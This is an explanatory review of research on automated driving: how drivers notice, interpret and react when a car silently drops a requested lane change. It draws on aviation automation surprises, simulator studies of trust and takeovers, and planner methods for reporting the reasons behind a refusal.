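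Some drivers will guess the cause correctly. After a year with the same car, a driver may have learned that traffic is usually the reason it drops a lane change, and look again before doing anything. This is harder to learn if the car also drops lane changes because of solid lines, sensor range or a setting, since most of the dropped lane changes may then have nothing to do with a vehicle behind.

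### Automation surprises in aircraft

Pilots had this problem long before drivers did. Palmer (1999), in *Murphi busts an altitude*, explains that an "automation surprise" occurs when an automatic system responds to users' inputs differently from how they expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that new automation in airliners had brought economic and safety benefits, but also new and sometimes surprising problems. They asked whether these problems were due to too much automation or to human error.

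Some years earlier, the psychologist Donald Norman had blamed problems with automation on "inappropriate feedback and interaction" rather than the amount of automation (*The “problem” of automation*, 1990). He argued that designers should assume errors will happen, and that a system should give its operators feedback all the time, not just when something has gone badly wrong. He also thought the automation of his day was at an awkward level of intelligence and should become either less or more intelligent. A car that only keeps its lane fits the less intelligent option because it has no lane-change request to drop, while a car that changes lanes on request and reports its refusals would be closer to the more intelligent one.

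One well-documented surprise, from a NASA simulator study with airline crews, looks a lot like a dropped request. New Electronics' *Implications for interface design when software and hardware disagree* retells it step by step. The crew had missed an approach to land and climbed back to about 2,000 feet when air traffic control told them to climb to 5,000. The pilot set the autopilot to climb to that height. During the climb, the pilot changed some other settings, and one of those changes switched the autopilot from climbing to a set height to climbing at a constant speed.

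A light came on to show that the aircraft was approaching its target height, and stayed on as the aircraft flew past it. The captain said, "Five thousand ... oops … it didn't arm." The altitude alarm went off as the aircraft approached 5,500 feet. The episode took less than 20 seconds.

The autopilot had at first accepted the crew's request, but a later setting had cancelled it. The light correctly showed that the aircraft was near 5,000 feet, but the crew could not tell from it whether the autopilot would level off there. Similarly, a driver cannot tell from a flashing indicator whether the car will still carry out the requested manoeuvre.

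An alarm that did not depend on the cancelled request alerted the crew that the aircraft had not levelled off. But a car that stays in its lane after a dropped request has not exceeded any limit, so there may be nothing to set off an alarm until the driver steers towards the other vehicle.

The computer scientist John Rushby used the same case to show how designers can find such surprises before anyone flies the aircraft. He describes both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model of it as sets of states with rules for moving between them, then has software search for sequences of events after which the two no longer match.

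The method also works on a lane-change request. In a driver's simple mental model, the indicator takes the car from "keeping its lane" to "about to change lanes", and the car leaves that state only by changing lanes. The planner can also return the car directly to "keeping its lane". If it does so without any light, sound or movement, the driver will still think the car is about to change lanes. A designer who compared the driver's model with the planner's on paper would find this mismatch within minutes.

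Mauro's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* separates two main causes of automation surprise, a poor mental model of the system and poor information about its current state, and argues that they need different remedies. A driver who doesn't know that the planner can refuse has a poor mental model, which a manual or a lesson could fix. The driver in the motorway example may know that refusals happen but still need information from the car, at four seconds, to tell whether one has happened.

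Norman later applied his argument to cars that need a trained driver ready to take over. Like Mütze, he worries that people who supervise nearly complete automation become complacent. A driver who is watching for a lane change that isn't going to happen has a different problem.

### Waiting for the car to act

The driving experiment closest to this kind of waiting is about braking. In *How do drivers respond to silent automation failures?*, Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues had 49 people follow a van at 100 km/h in a motion simulator. The participants drove first with ordinary cruise control, which holds a speed and never brakes for traffic, and then with adaptive cruise control, which slows down to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead.

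The van braked six times on each drive. On the second drive, the adaptive system did not respond the third and sixth times the van braked. It kept the car at 100 km/h and gave no warning. The drivers knew that the study was about driver assistance, but nobody had told them that the system would fail.

Drivers braked clearly later when the adaptive system failed than they did with ordinary cruise control, which always left braking to them. They also reacted faster to the second failure than to the first. Everyone drove with ordinary cruise control first, which gave them six braking events as practice. Without that practice, the delay might well have been longer.

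Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues explain the delay with a model in which the driver gradually accumulates evidence that they need to brake. The evidence is "looming", meaning how fast the van grows in the driver's view relative to its size, which is roughly one divided by the time left before a collision. What counts is how much looming there is beyond what the driver expected:

rate of accumulation = k × (actual looming − expected looming) − m + noise

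The driver brakes when the total evidence reaches 1. A driver using ordinary cruise control expects no looming, but one using adaptive cruise control expects some, because the van will get a little closer even when the system brakes properly. Some of the looming therefore seems normal, and the evidence of danger builds up more slowly.

The fitted values for ordinary cruise control were k = 4.8 and m = 0.025. If the looming stays at 0.1 per second and there is no noise, a driver who expects none of it brakes after 1/(0.48 − 0.025) ≈ 2.2 seconds. A driver who expects half of it brakes after 1/(0.24 − 0.025) ≈ 4.7 seconds. In a real emergency the looming would keep growing, so both drivers would brake sooner, but expecting some of the looming would still delay braking.

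With the same values, the model predicted the average braking times after the adaptive system failed. A rival model, in which drivers are less alert when they supervise automation, fitted the spread of the times better. But it needed a new value of k for the adaptive system, and the data did not confirm its prediction that the delay would depend strongly on how hard the van braked. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues did not measure alertness, and both explanations could be partly true.

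The drivers' own accounts suggest that expectations helped them notice failures. When asked what had first alerted them, 27 of the 49 said that the car had not responded as they expected, mostly because it didn't slow down. Another 12 noticed that the van was getting too close, and nine noticed no failure, even though they had experienced two.

A driver who has signalled also expects the car to act, so the first few seconds without a response look normal. The drivers behind the van had a second source of evidence, because they could see the van getting closer. After a dropped lane change, the only evidence is that the car has stayed in its lane.

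### Slow failures and busy minds

Drivers also take longer to respond when a failure develops slowly. Mole and colleagues had 20 people supervise an automated car on a bend in a simulator, at about 18 mph (29 km/h) with no other traffic. At some point in each 15-second trial, a small steering error made the car drift towards the edge of the road. The drivers could take over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

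Mole and colleagues defined the severity of a failure as the time the car would take to leave the road if the driver did nothing. They repeated four severities, from 2.2 to 9.6 seconds, and mixed in 24 others so that drivers could not learn the pattern. In half the trials, drivers also listened to a stream of spoken letters, pressing a button for certain letters and counting them.

Without the listening task, the average result was close to a straight line:

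time left at takeover = 0.33 s + 0.36 × severity

In the most severe repeated failure, where the car would have left the road after 2.2 seconds, the equation gives a takeover after 1.1 seconds, with 1.1 seconds left. In the mildest, where the car would have left the road after 9.6 seconds, it gives a takeover after 5.8 seconds, with 3.8 seconds left. So drivers waited for some of the extra time and kept the rest as a margin. Their timing also varied more in the milder failures.

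The listening task reduced the margin by about 0.1 seconds on average and made the timing roughly 10% more variable. Drivers also turned the wheel about 12% less for the same margin. These effects are small, but they matter in severe failures. For a car that would leave the road in two seconds, the model predicts that drivers take over too late 1.3% of the time without the task and 4.4% with it.

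Drivers left the road only nine times in the experiment, but they knew that failures were coming and practised on dozens of them. If surprise delayed a driver's response by one second, as research on takeover requests suggests it might, the model predicts that the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of failures where it stopped turning and went straight on in a typical rural or motorway bend.

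This equation doesn't apply to a dropped lane change. Because the car never drifts, the severity and the predicted response time are both infinite, yet real drivers do notice at some point. The result still suggests that people rely heavily on errors they can see building up, and a dropped request doesn't produce that kind of error.

Mole and colleagues also found that the same person's timing varied more from trial to trial than average timing varied between people. If that holds for lane changes, designers can't assume that a driver will have noticed a refusal after a set number of seconds, even in a car with only one regular driver.

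### Where drivers look when nothing explains the change

The outcome of the motorway example depends on the mirror check, so it matters where drivers look when they suspect that something has changed. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, tracked the eyes of 30 drivers on a three-lane motorway in a motion simulator. The automation switched itself off 12 times for each driver, with no sound or warning message. The steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees, and a status icon on the dashboard changed.

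On one drive, people only had to watch the road and read words aloud from roadside signs. On the other, they also played a game on a touchscreen in the centre of the dashboard, finding the upward arrow in a grid of arrows. All the drivers eventually responded to every failure, but the game increased the average takeover time from about 1.5 to 2.2 seconds (the paper's text swaps these two figures). Cars strayed out of their lane 50 times, 35 of them on the drive with the game.

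Drivers took an average of 2.4 seconds to respond on straight roads, compared with 1.5 seconds on bends. On a bend the car soon points the wrong way, while on a straight road it carries on much as before for a while. A dropped lane change on a straight motorway is even harder to notice from the car's movement.

After a failure, people looked at the dashboard for an explanation. Without the game, the share of their fixations on the instrument display and steering wheel rose from 19% in the ten seconds before the failure to 33% in the two seconds after, while the share on the road ahead fell from 75% to 64%. They kept checking the display for about six seconds before looking more at the road and the side mirrors again. With the game, they almost never glanced at the side mirrors after a failure.

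If the driver in the motorway example responds to the car's inaction in the same way, they will spend the fifth and sixth seconds looking at the instrument panel while the fast car closes from 23 m to 15 m. In the simulator, drivers could at least learn what had happened from the changed icon. After a dropped request, the panel correctly shows that the automation is still on, but not that the request was dropped.

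A message on the instrument panel could draw the driver's eyes there as well. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022), 30 Volvo employees drove on a ring road in Gothenburg in a car that seemed to drive itself but was controlled by a person in the back seat, using a steering wheel and pedals the participants couldn't see. To request a takeover, the car sounded a tone and displayed a message and a countdown on the panel.

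The share of the drivers' gaze that was on the road fell from 37% when the request came to 8% one second later. Most drivers looked at the panel at least twice in the first six seconds, and their attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to the level of manual driving.

These drivers had no duty to supervise, and many had been looking at a phone or magazine. They also had to press two buttons and watch the panel to see whether it had worked, which a refusal message would not require. The fall to 8% is therefore probably a worst case, but it does show that a message can take the driver's eyes off the traffic it is about. Looking at the instrument panel for two seconds while a car closes at 8 m/s would use up much of the time the message gained.

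Looking in the right direction may not be enough either. Louw and colleagues cite a test-track study by Victor et al. in which more than a quarter of the drivers hit a stationary car or a rubbish bag while looking at it, despite detailed instructions about the system's limits. So a driver who looks in the mirror could see the fast car and still assume that the automation will deal with it, at least while they think the automation is changing lanes.

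### Showing drivers what the software has detected

Wang and colleagues, in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether a display could help drivers catch failures that the car doesn't announce. They divided 48 drivers into four groups. One had no extra display. The others saw graphics laid over the road ahead, as a head-up display on the windscreen would show them:

- coloured boxes and labels around the objects that the software had detected
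- a green line for the path that the car planned to take over the next three to five seconds, with its stopping area
- the boxes and the path together

Half the drivers in each group drove by day and half at night. Each driver faced six failures in a simulated city, three with hazards in plain view and three with hazards hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. During a failure, either the box around the hazard was missing, the green path ran through the hazard, or both. There was no alarm, so the driver had to spot the error and steer or brake.

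After each event, the drivers rated their situation awareness, their trust in the system and how safe they had felt. The boxes raised awareness ratings by 0.61 points over no display, with ratings ranging from 2.3 to 7. The planned path did not raise them significantly in a direct comparison. The boxes and path together did worse than the boxes alone, perhaps because the view was too cluttered.

The pattern for trust was nearly the reverse. The planned path raised trust by about 16 points and the combined display raised it by 21, against an average of 46, while the boxes alone made no significant difference. It seems slightly worrying that drivers who had watched the car plan a path through a hazard trusted it more than drivers who had seen no path.

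Drivers took over successfully in about 85% of the events. The type of display had no significant direct effect on success, but Wang and colleagues report an indirect one. Drivers with a display rated their awareness higher, and drivers who rated their awareness higher were more likely to take over in time. This indirect effect was significant for all three displays and largest for the boxes.

The indirect result needs some caution because drivers gave their ratings after the event, when they knew how it had gone. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may well remember having been more aware than someone who hit one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Each group also had only 12 drivers, so the study could have missed moderate differences between displays.

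Lighting and visibility mattered more than the display. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night, and about a second earlier when the hazard was in plain view. The results for awareness at night are unclear, because it is lower than by day in the tables but higher in the discussion.

Displaying the planned path might be more useful for a dropped request than it was here. The path would run straight ahead in the driver's own lane, so a driver expecting a lane change could see that none was coming. This would correct the error of projection at three seconds or earlier. It would not correct the error of perception, because a windscreen display covers the view ahead and the fast car is behind. The driver might then steer out by hand even sooner, with no better picture of the gap.

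### What carries over to a dropped request

None of these experiments tests a dropped request. In all the simulator failures described here, the automation steers or brakes wrongly, misses a hazard or switches off, and the driver has to intervene. After a dropped request, the car keeps driving safely in its lane and the driver doesn't have to do anything.

A quick takeover is a good result in the experiments, but in the motorway example the driver who steers at six seconds causes a near miss and the one who waits until nine is safe. Slower reactions under mental load could protect a driver who would otherwise have steered too early. The response times reported by Mole and colleagues and by Louw and colleagues therefore can't be used to estimate how dangerous a dropped request is, and adding them to the timeline would give a misleadingly precise number.

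The driver also requested the manoeuvre, so they know what should happen and roughly when. This makes them likely to notice a dropped lane change sooner than a fault they had no reason to expect. They have probably looked in the mirror within the last few seconds, which should also help. But unlike the drivers in these experiments, they have a reason to think they have already dealt with the traffic.

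The effect of expecting the car to act does seem to carry over to lane changes. Drivers waited for the adaptive cruise control to brake because it normally did, and there is no obvious reason they would treat a lane change differently. The tendency to look at the instrument panel for an explanation probably carries over too, although a driver who wants to change lanes has a stronger reason to look in the mirror than the drivers in Louw and colleagues' simulator, who only had to get back into their lane.

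The largest difference between a refused manoeuvre and the situation in Wang and colleagues' study is that, after a refusal, the software has detected the vehicle that matters. In the study, the software had missed the hazard, so the display could reveal it only by leaving it unmarked. A display or message that told the driver about the detected vehicle would be easier to understand than a missing box, so the modest benefits in that study may understate what is possible.

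There is some evidence against relying on teaching drivers that requests sometimes fail, even though this would be cheaper than changing the car. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) tested 32 drivers in a simulator in which the car suddenly braked for no reason. The correct response was to press the accelerator, which overrides the braking. Half the drivers had received the kind of information that a real owner's manual gives, but 25 of the 32 failed to override the braking, so at least nine of the 16 informed drivers must have failed.

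Teaching drivers to check their mirrors might work better than teaching them to press the accelerator while the car is braking, because only the second goes against instinct. Drivers taught to check their mirrors still could not tell when the planner had rejected a requested manoeuvre.

In the same study's second scenario, the car drifted into the oncoming lane on a bend, and none of the 32 drivers managed to stay in their lane. Volkswagen and Tesla cars had drifted in the same way in the researchers' road tests, where the warning to take over the steering appeared only after the car had crossed the centre line. A refusal message that came after the driver had begun to steer would be similarly late.

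These groups could study a dropped request in the simulators they already have. The driver would signal for a lane change with a fast car coming up behind, and the automation would stay in its lane, either silently or with a message. Five seconds later, researchers could pause the simulation and question the driver, a method that *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* lists among the standard ways of measuring awareness. They could ask where the nearest car behind is (perception), why the driver's own car hasn't changed lanes (comprehension) and what it will do next (projection).

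Other drivers would have to continue without the pause, since the questions themselves would remind people to look. The useful measurements for these drivers would be whether they checked the mirror again before steering and how much room they left, rather than how quickly they took over. The silent condition should also include refusals when the road behind is empty. Otherwise drivers would soon learn that there is traffic behind whenever the car stays in its lane, which a driver in a real car can't assume.

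## What refusals do to trust and takeovers

A dropped request can affect how a driver uses the car long afterwards, and much of this effect depends on trust. Some drivers may stop requesting lane changes, while others may keep requesting them but take the wheel sooner whenever the car hesitates.

### What trust is based on

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. A driver can trust the lane-change function and still steer by hand because it's quicker.

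According to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation on three kinds of information. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it. For a lane-change function, a driver might know that it usually works (performance), that it measures the gap to the car behind (process) and that its designers meant it for motorways (purpose).

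People also infer one kind of information from another. A driver who has watched the car change lanes smoothly twenty times will probably assume that it judges gaps well, even without knowing how it does so. Trust can be quite stable when it rests on several kinds of information but is fragile when it rests on only one. It also falls when what people see contradicts what they had inferred.

When the car drops a request for a lane change, the driver can see only its performance, which looks bad because the car didn't change lanes. The process behind that decision may have worked perfectly, but the driver has no sign that it ran.

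### Two opposite mistakes

Suppose a driver asks for 20 lane changes in a month. The car completes 14 safely and silently refuses six, five because a vehicle was coming up too fast from behind and one because the car failed to detect a clear lane marking. A driver who counts completed lane changes will conclude that the function works 70% of the time, but one who knew the reasons would conclude that the car made the right decision 19 times out of 20, or 95%. Without an explanation, the driver sees the five sound refusals as failures, even though they are some of the best evidence that the car is careful.

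This driver trusts the car too little, which Lee and See call distrust. Distrust can lead to disuse, where people reject automation that would have helped them. It could also lead the driver to overrule the car when it has detected something they have missed.

The opposite mistake is to assume that the car is still looking for a gap after it has dropped the manoeuvre. A driver approaching an exit may then wait too long to take over. A good record makes this overtrust worse, because a driver whose last 14 requests succeeded has more reason to keep waiting than one who has never seen the function work.

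A driver whose request is dropped can trust the car too much for ten seconds and then too little for the rest of the week. A single trust rating at the end of the drive would capture only the distrust.

Lee and See also describe how specific trust can be. The Tesla owner whose signals did nothing for 150 miles still left Autosteer on all day, which was reasonable because the steering worked. Trust can also follow moment-to-moment changes in what the automation can do, but this is much harder when the automation drops a request. For example, the range of the rear sensors can rule out a lane change at low speed, but a driver who doesn't know this can't adjust their trust to match.

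### Judging a refusal from the truck behind

In one simulator study, *Analysis of Truck Driver Behavior to Design Different Lane Change Styles*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2020) asked drivers about lane changes that an automated vehicle had rejected. They first recorded how 12 professional truck drivers changed lanes, then used the distances these drivers kept to build aggressive, medium and conservative versions of an automated lane change.

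The same 12 drivers then judged the automation from another truck. Each was in the target lane, behind the 45, 55 or 65 m gap that the automated truck might move into. If the automated truck stayed in its own lane, the drivers read in the questionnaire that the system had judged the situation dangerous, and answered whether they agreed.

At the 45 m gap, the average answer was 3.25 out of 5 for the medium version and 3.42 for the conservative one, only slightly above the midpoint of 3. A 12 m truck in a 45 m gap leaves 33 m to split between front and back, and in a pilot test Wang and colleagues had found that a 40 m gap was short for a professional driver. The answers also varied widely, so some drivers must have disagreed with the refusal even though they knew the reason for it and were the ones it protected.

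After three trials with each version, the drivers rated its reliability on a scale from 1 to 3. Most ratings fell between 2 and 3, with no significant difference between versions. Judging by which trials the researchers compared, the conservative version refused two of the three gaps and the aggressive one refused none. So drivers may disagree with a refusal without thinking the system unreliable, at least when they know why it refused. But with only twelve drivers and a three-point scale, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

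None of these drivers had requested the lane change or lost any time because of it. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry would probably be less patient. The study also had no silent condition, so it can't show how much of the drivers' tolerance came from the explanation.

### A refusal with and without a reason

The closest recent test of a refused request comes from a firefighting computer game. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people search a burning building with a robot that helped them put out the larger fires. Halfway through, the robot declined to come when the player called. Half the players saw the message "I'm busy." The others saw that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. In both cases, the robot was available again after 30 seconds.

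The players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

| | Just before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The robot's trust rating fell by nearly half after the refusal, whether or not it gave a reason. By the end, players who were given a reason had regained about 98% of the trust they had lost, and the others had regained about half. Webb and colleagues suggest that the immediate emotional response to a refusal may be separate from the judgement people form later. If drivers react the same way, an explanation won't stop them being annoyed when the car stays in its lane, and researchers who measured trust only in the next few seconds would wrongly conclude that explanations don't work.

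A longer trust questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, gives weaker support. Scores fell by 6.4 points when players weren't given the reason and by 5.8 when they were. Only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the two are so close that this is little evidence of a difference.

Players who got only "I'm busy" still knew that the robot had received the request and wasn't coming, so the experiment measured only what a reason adds to a refusal. Complete silence might do more damage, or it might do less at first, because a driver who hasn't noticed the refusal can't yet be annoyed by it.

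There is some evidence that silence does not always reduce trust. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) put 41 passengers in a virtual fully automated car and compared two versions of a voice assistant. One spoke at every event on the road, while the other spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. Passengers found the selective version much less disruptive and trusted it about as much.

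But these passengers had not asked the car for anything. Hamid and colleagues also considered what passengers could already see when deciding where the assistant should stay silent, and after a dropped lane change there is often nothing to see.

### When the driver refuses the car

Drivers may also need to be able to check the explanation. Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior* with the roles reversed, so the car proposed overtaking and the driver could refuse.

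In one simulator study, 28 people rode along a two-lane country road in fog that cut visibility to 50 m. The car's simulated radar worked through the fog. On each of four stretches, the car caught up with a slower vehicle and began to overtake. If the driver rejected the manoeuvre by pressing the brake, the car pulled in behind the slower vehicle and carried on.

Half the drivers had a display with a bird's-eye view of the road, including any oncoming traffic. Half of those with the display and half of those without it met oncoming traffic, which made four groups of seven. Only drivers with both the display and oncoming traffic could check the car's information, by watching whether a vehicle on the display came out of the fog when it should.

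Those drivers rejected 18% of the overtakes. The other three groups rejected 68% on average, with no significant differences between them. Drivers who could check the display also felt less conflict with the car. Drivers with the display but no oncoming traffic trusted the car less and felt more conflict with it than drivers with no display.

Woide and colleagues think that drivers who never saw the display show an oncoming vehicle concluded that the car couldn't detect one. The display had always shown the slower vehicle ahead correctly, but this did not seem to reassure them about oncoming traffic. Trust was again quite specific, so a driver who has often seen the display match the traffic ahead might still doubt it when it shows a fast car behind.

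The small groups limit what can be concluded from these results. Each group had seven drivers making four overtakes each, so 18% is five rejections out of 28. If one more of the seven drivers had rejected every overtake, the figure would have risen by up to 14 percentage points. The estimated effect on rejections was only just statistically significant, and plausible values range from almost nothing to very large. It seems fair to conclude that being able to check the information can matter a lot, but the size of the reduction in rejections remains uncertain.

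Reversing the roles also makes a mistake more dangerous. A driver who wrongly rejected an overtake ended up behind a slow vehicle, but one who wrongly overrules the car's refusal steers into a lane that another vehicle may be about to occupy. On a clear day, though, a driver can check a warning about a car behind by looking in the mirror, which is easier than waiting for headlights to appear out of fog.

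The players in Webb and colleagues' study apparently had no way to check the robot's explanation about the evacuation, but it still helped, perhaps because the robot had already helped them several times and soon did so again. Believing it also required very little of them, whereas the drivers had to sit through an overtake in fog.

### Why drivers take over

Drivers take the wheel for reasons besides trust. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's Autopilot, most of whom also used an early version of Full Self-Driving. One driver said that when there wasn't quite enough space for a motorway lane change, the car would "just stay there, and stick there with blinker on", which held up or confused the people behind. The driver felt unsafe and took control.

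The car had started this lane change itself, so no request was dropped, and the driver already knew why it was stuck. The effect on other people made the driver uncomfortable. Another driver felt ashamed when the indicator came on, someone made room, and the car didn't need to change lanes after all.

The same pressure could follow a dropped request. If someone in the next lane has slowed down because of the driver's signal, the driver may feel obliged to use the gap. An explanation would not remove that pressure, but a prompt refusal would let the driver cancel the signal before anyone made room.

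Some drivers take over before the car can miss a manoeuvre. One does so after a right turn if the car has to cross several lanes straight away, having learned that it moves over so slowly that it seems likely to get stuck.

The interviews also suggest that an unexplained event does not always do lasting damage to trust. When a car beeped and signalled for its driver to take over for no obvious reason, the driver steered for 30 seconds, switched the system back on at the next corner and found that it worked. Another driver stopped using the system for about a month after the car braked suddenly from 80 to about 40 mph on a clear day with traffic close behind. A lane change that doesn't happen is probably more like the takeover request than the sudden braking, unless it ends in a near miss.

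Nordhoff and De Winter recruited through online Tesla communities, and 91% of the people they interviewed were men, so their sample may be more forgiving of the technology than most owners. They asked why people disengage the automation, not how often requests fail, and their list of reasons has no separate category for requested manoeuvres that the car did not perform.

Taking over can also stop trust from recovering. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021), Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues model trust as changing after each incident on the road. It may rise if the driver leaves the car in control and sees it succeed, and fall if the car fails. Drivers with less trust are more likely to take over at the next incident. A driver who changes lanes by hand after five seconds won't see that the car would have moved over after eight. The model has only two outcomes, success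 and failure, and a driver who gets no explanation will probably count a sound refusal as a failure.

### Feeling in control

Asking for a manoeuvre also changes how drivers see their own part in what happens. In *Adjustable Automation and Manoeuvre Control in Automated Driving*, Siebert, Radtke and colleagues (2019) had 42 mostly young people use a simulator in three ways: driving by hand, riding in an automated car they could not influence, and commanding lane changes and overtakes with a small joystick. The participants rated three statements from 1 to 5.

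| | By hand | Commanding manoeuvres | Automation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was always in control of the situation" | 3.48 | 2.50 | 1.52 |
| "I felt that I could always intervene in time" | 3.62 | 2.29 | 1.76 |
| "If an accident happens I am responsible" | 3.45 | 3.14 | 2.12 |

People who commanded manoeuvres felt almost as responsible for an accident as when driving by hand, and the difference was not significant. But they did not feel significantly more able to intervene in time than people who only watched.

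When the car drops a request without notice, the driver feels answerable for a decision but can't tell whether the car is acting on it. That could be uncomfortable. Taking the wheel would settle the matter, which may be part of its appeal. Siebert and colleagues did not test this, because their simulator never refused a command, and any movement of the joystick triggered whichever manoeuvre the researchers had planned. They say a real system would have to tell drivers when a manoeuvre is impracticable.

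They also worry that drivers who feel more in control might use such a device to avoid a collision, though the ratings gave little sign that people saw the joystick that way. If a driver did signal for a lane change to get around an obstacle and the car silently refused, even two seconds of waiting could be too long.

### When an explanation is not enough

A driver can understand a refusal and still overrule it. *Law and Order* (2024) surveyed 49 people about situations in which a passenger wants an automated car to do something illegal. They wanted cars that obey the law, but they would intervene to get their way. Telling a driver that the car won't cross a solid line may therefore make a takeover better informed without preventing it. That is still better than having the driver cross the line because they think the car has a fault.

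If the car can discuss its decision, some people will try to persuade it to change that decision. *Exploring Passenger-Automated Vehicle Negotiation Utilizing Large Language Models for Natural Interaction* (Stampf, Colley and colleagues, 2024) found that people preferred communication that adapted to them but often tried to outsmart the system.

A wrong explanation can itself reduce drivers' trust. In a simulated driving study with 232 participants, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) found that errors in a car's explanations made people less comfortable relying on it and led them to rate its driving as worse, although the driving had not changed. If BlueCruise displays a message that drivers cancelled a lane change when they believe they did not, some of them may start to doubt its steering too.

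### Repeated refusals and trust repair

A driver who uses the lane-change function every day will have many requests refused, so the effect of the tenth refusal may matter more than the effect of the first. Studies of repeated robot failures offer some clues. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot arm that failed in every second puzzle. The arm froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. Some people saw the same failure three times, and others saw three different ones.

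Repeating the same failure did less damage to trust and to the robot's perceived intelligence than a series of different failures. People can presumably get used to a fault they recognise. Silent refusals all look the same to the driver, but their causes differ, so the driver can't predict the next one. In other studies that Tabatabaei and colleagues review, predictability is a large part of what lets trust in a system grow despite its errors.

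The robot also reacted to its failures in one of three ways: it carried on as if nothing had happened, apologised and said that something might have gone wrong, or named the problem and apologised. People rated it higher when it acknowledged the failure, even if it could not say what the failure was. This suggests that reporting a refusal could help even when a car can't give a reason. When the robot named a misplaced or dropped piece, it also corrected the mistake, so some of the benefit of full explanations may have come from the correction.

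An apology makes more sense from a robot that has dropped a puzzle piece than from a car that was right not to move into another road user's path. Apologising for a correct refusal might even confirm the driver's impression that the car had failed.

Apologies, explanations and promises also seem to lose their power to restore people's belief in a robot's ability and integrity as violations add up, according to research cited in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026). Trust falls further when a robot breaks a promise than when it has made none. The Super Cruise message "Looking for an opening" promises only an attempt, but if it said the car would change lanes shortly, every later refusal would break a promise.

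## How to report a refusal

A car can report why it refused a lane change only if its planner keeps the reason, and Autoware's planner discards it. The planner therefore needs to be changed to keep the reason before anyone chooses a symbol or sound to report it.

### Keeping every failed check

The planner should store a reason code for each check that a candidate path fails, much as the draft table for Autoware's Trajectory Selector would. It should keep checking a path after the first failure, because otherwise the stored reason depends on the order of the checks. This adds little work, since a hundred paths and ten checks give a thousand yes-or-no results, and the planner needs the full set only when no path passes.

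It is harder to choose one reason from so many. Suppose a driver signals with a van alongside and a junction ahead, and the planner rejects a hundred paths:

- 55 paths need too much road and stray over the edge of the target lane
- 35 paths need too much road and come too close to the van
- 10 paths come too close to the van and have no other fault

"Too little road" is the most common failure, affecting 90 paths. More road alone would not make any of them pass, but ten paths would pass if the van were gone. The message should be about the van, because reporting the most common failure would mislead the driver.

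### The smallest change that would help

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in software that plans tasks. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) defines a minimal unsolvable subset as a group of goals that no plan can satisfy together, though dropping any one of them makes the rest of the group achievable. It defines a minimal correction set as a group of goals where giving up all of them makes the task solvable, but giving up only some does not. In the paper's example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match clash, so together they form the minimal unsolvable subset, and either one alone is a minimal correction set.

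The definitions also work for rejected paths, with checks in place of goals. Let Fᵢ be the set of checks that path i fails. Waiving a set of checks R lets path i through exactly when

Fᵢ ⊆ R

which means that R includes everything path i failed. The minimal corrections are therefore the failure sets that do not contain another path's smaller failure set. Here they are {van} and {road, edge}. The minimal unsolvable subsets are the smallest groups of checks that include at least one failure from every path, which gives {van, road} and {van, edge}.

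The van blocks only some of the paths, so a full explanation of why the car can't change lanes has to mention both the van and whatever blocks the others. But if the driver wants to know what would have to change, mentioning the van is enough.

There can be many such sets. In the main task that Fouilhé and colleagues gave their users, 19 goals produced 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. They point out that any one set is enough to answer a question, though some are more relevant than others.

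*Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) suggests how to rank the possible reasons for a refusal. It defines an "excuse" as a small change to the starting situation that would let the software find a plan. If someone tells a household robot to tidy a table behind a locked kitchen door, a good excuse is that the door is locked. The method rules out changes that simply grant the goal or include anything unnecessary. It then gives each remaining change a penalty and picks the one with the lowest.

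When a report explains what would make a refused lane change possible, it should favour changes that are likely to happen soon or that the driver can safely make. A van may well drop back, but the car can't get better sensors during a journey. Some changes are easy to calculate but unwise to suggest. In the earlier example of a car with short-range sensors stuck behind a lorry, the smallest change is to speed up slightly, but recommending this would send the driver towards the back of the lorry.

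Robotics researchers also look for the smallest physical change that would open a path. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) describes methods that find the fewest obstacles to remove, or the shortest distance to move them. A car could use that distance to decide whether to wait, since a van that has to drop back five metres is worth waiting for and a solid queue probably isn't.

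General methods are too slow for this. *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning* (Rath, Jindal and Thomas, 2026) presents software that can identify which obstacles separate a robot arm from its target, but it takes seconds for an arm with four joints and up to four minutes for one with five. The problem is much easier for a lane-change planner, which only has to compare the failure sets of paths it has already tested.

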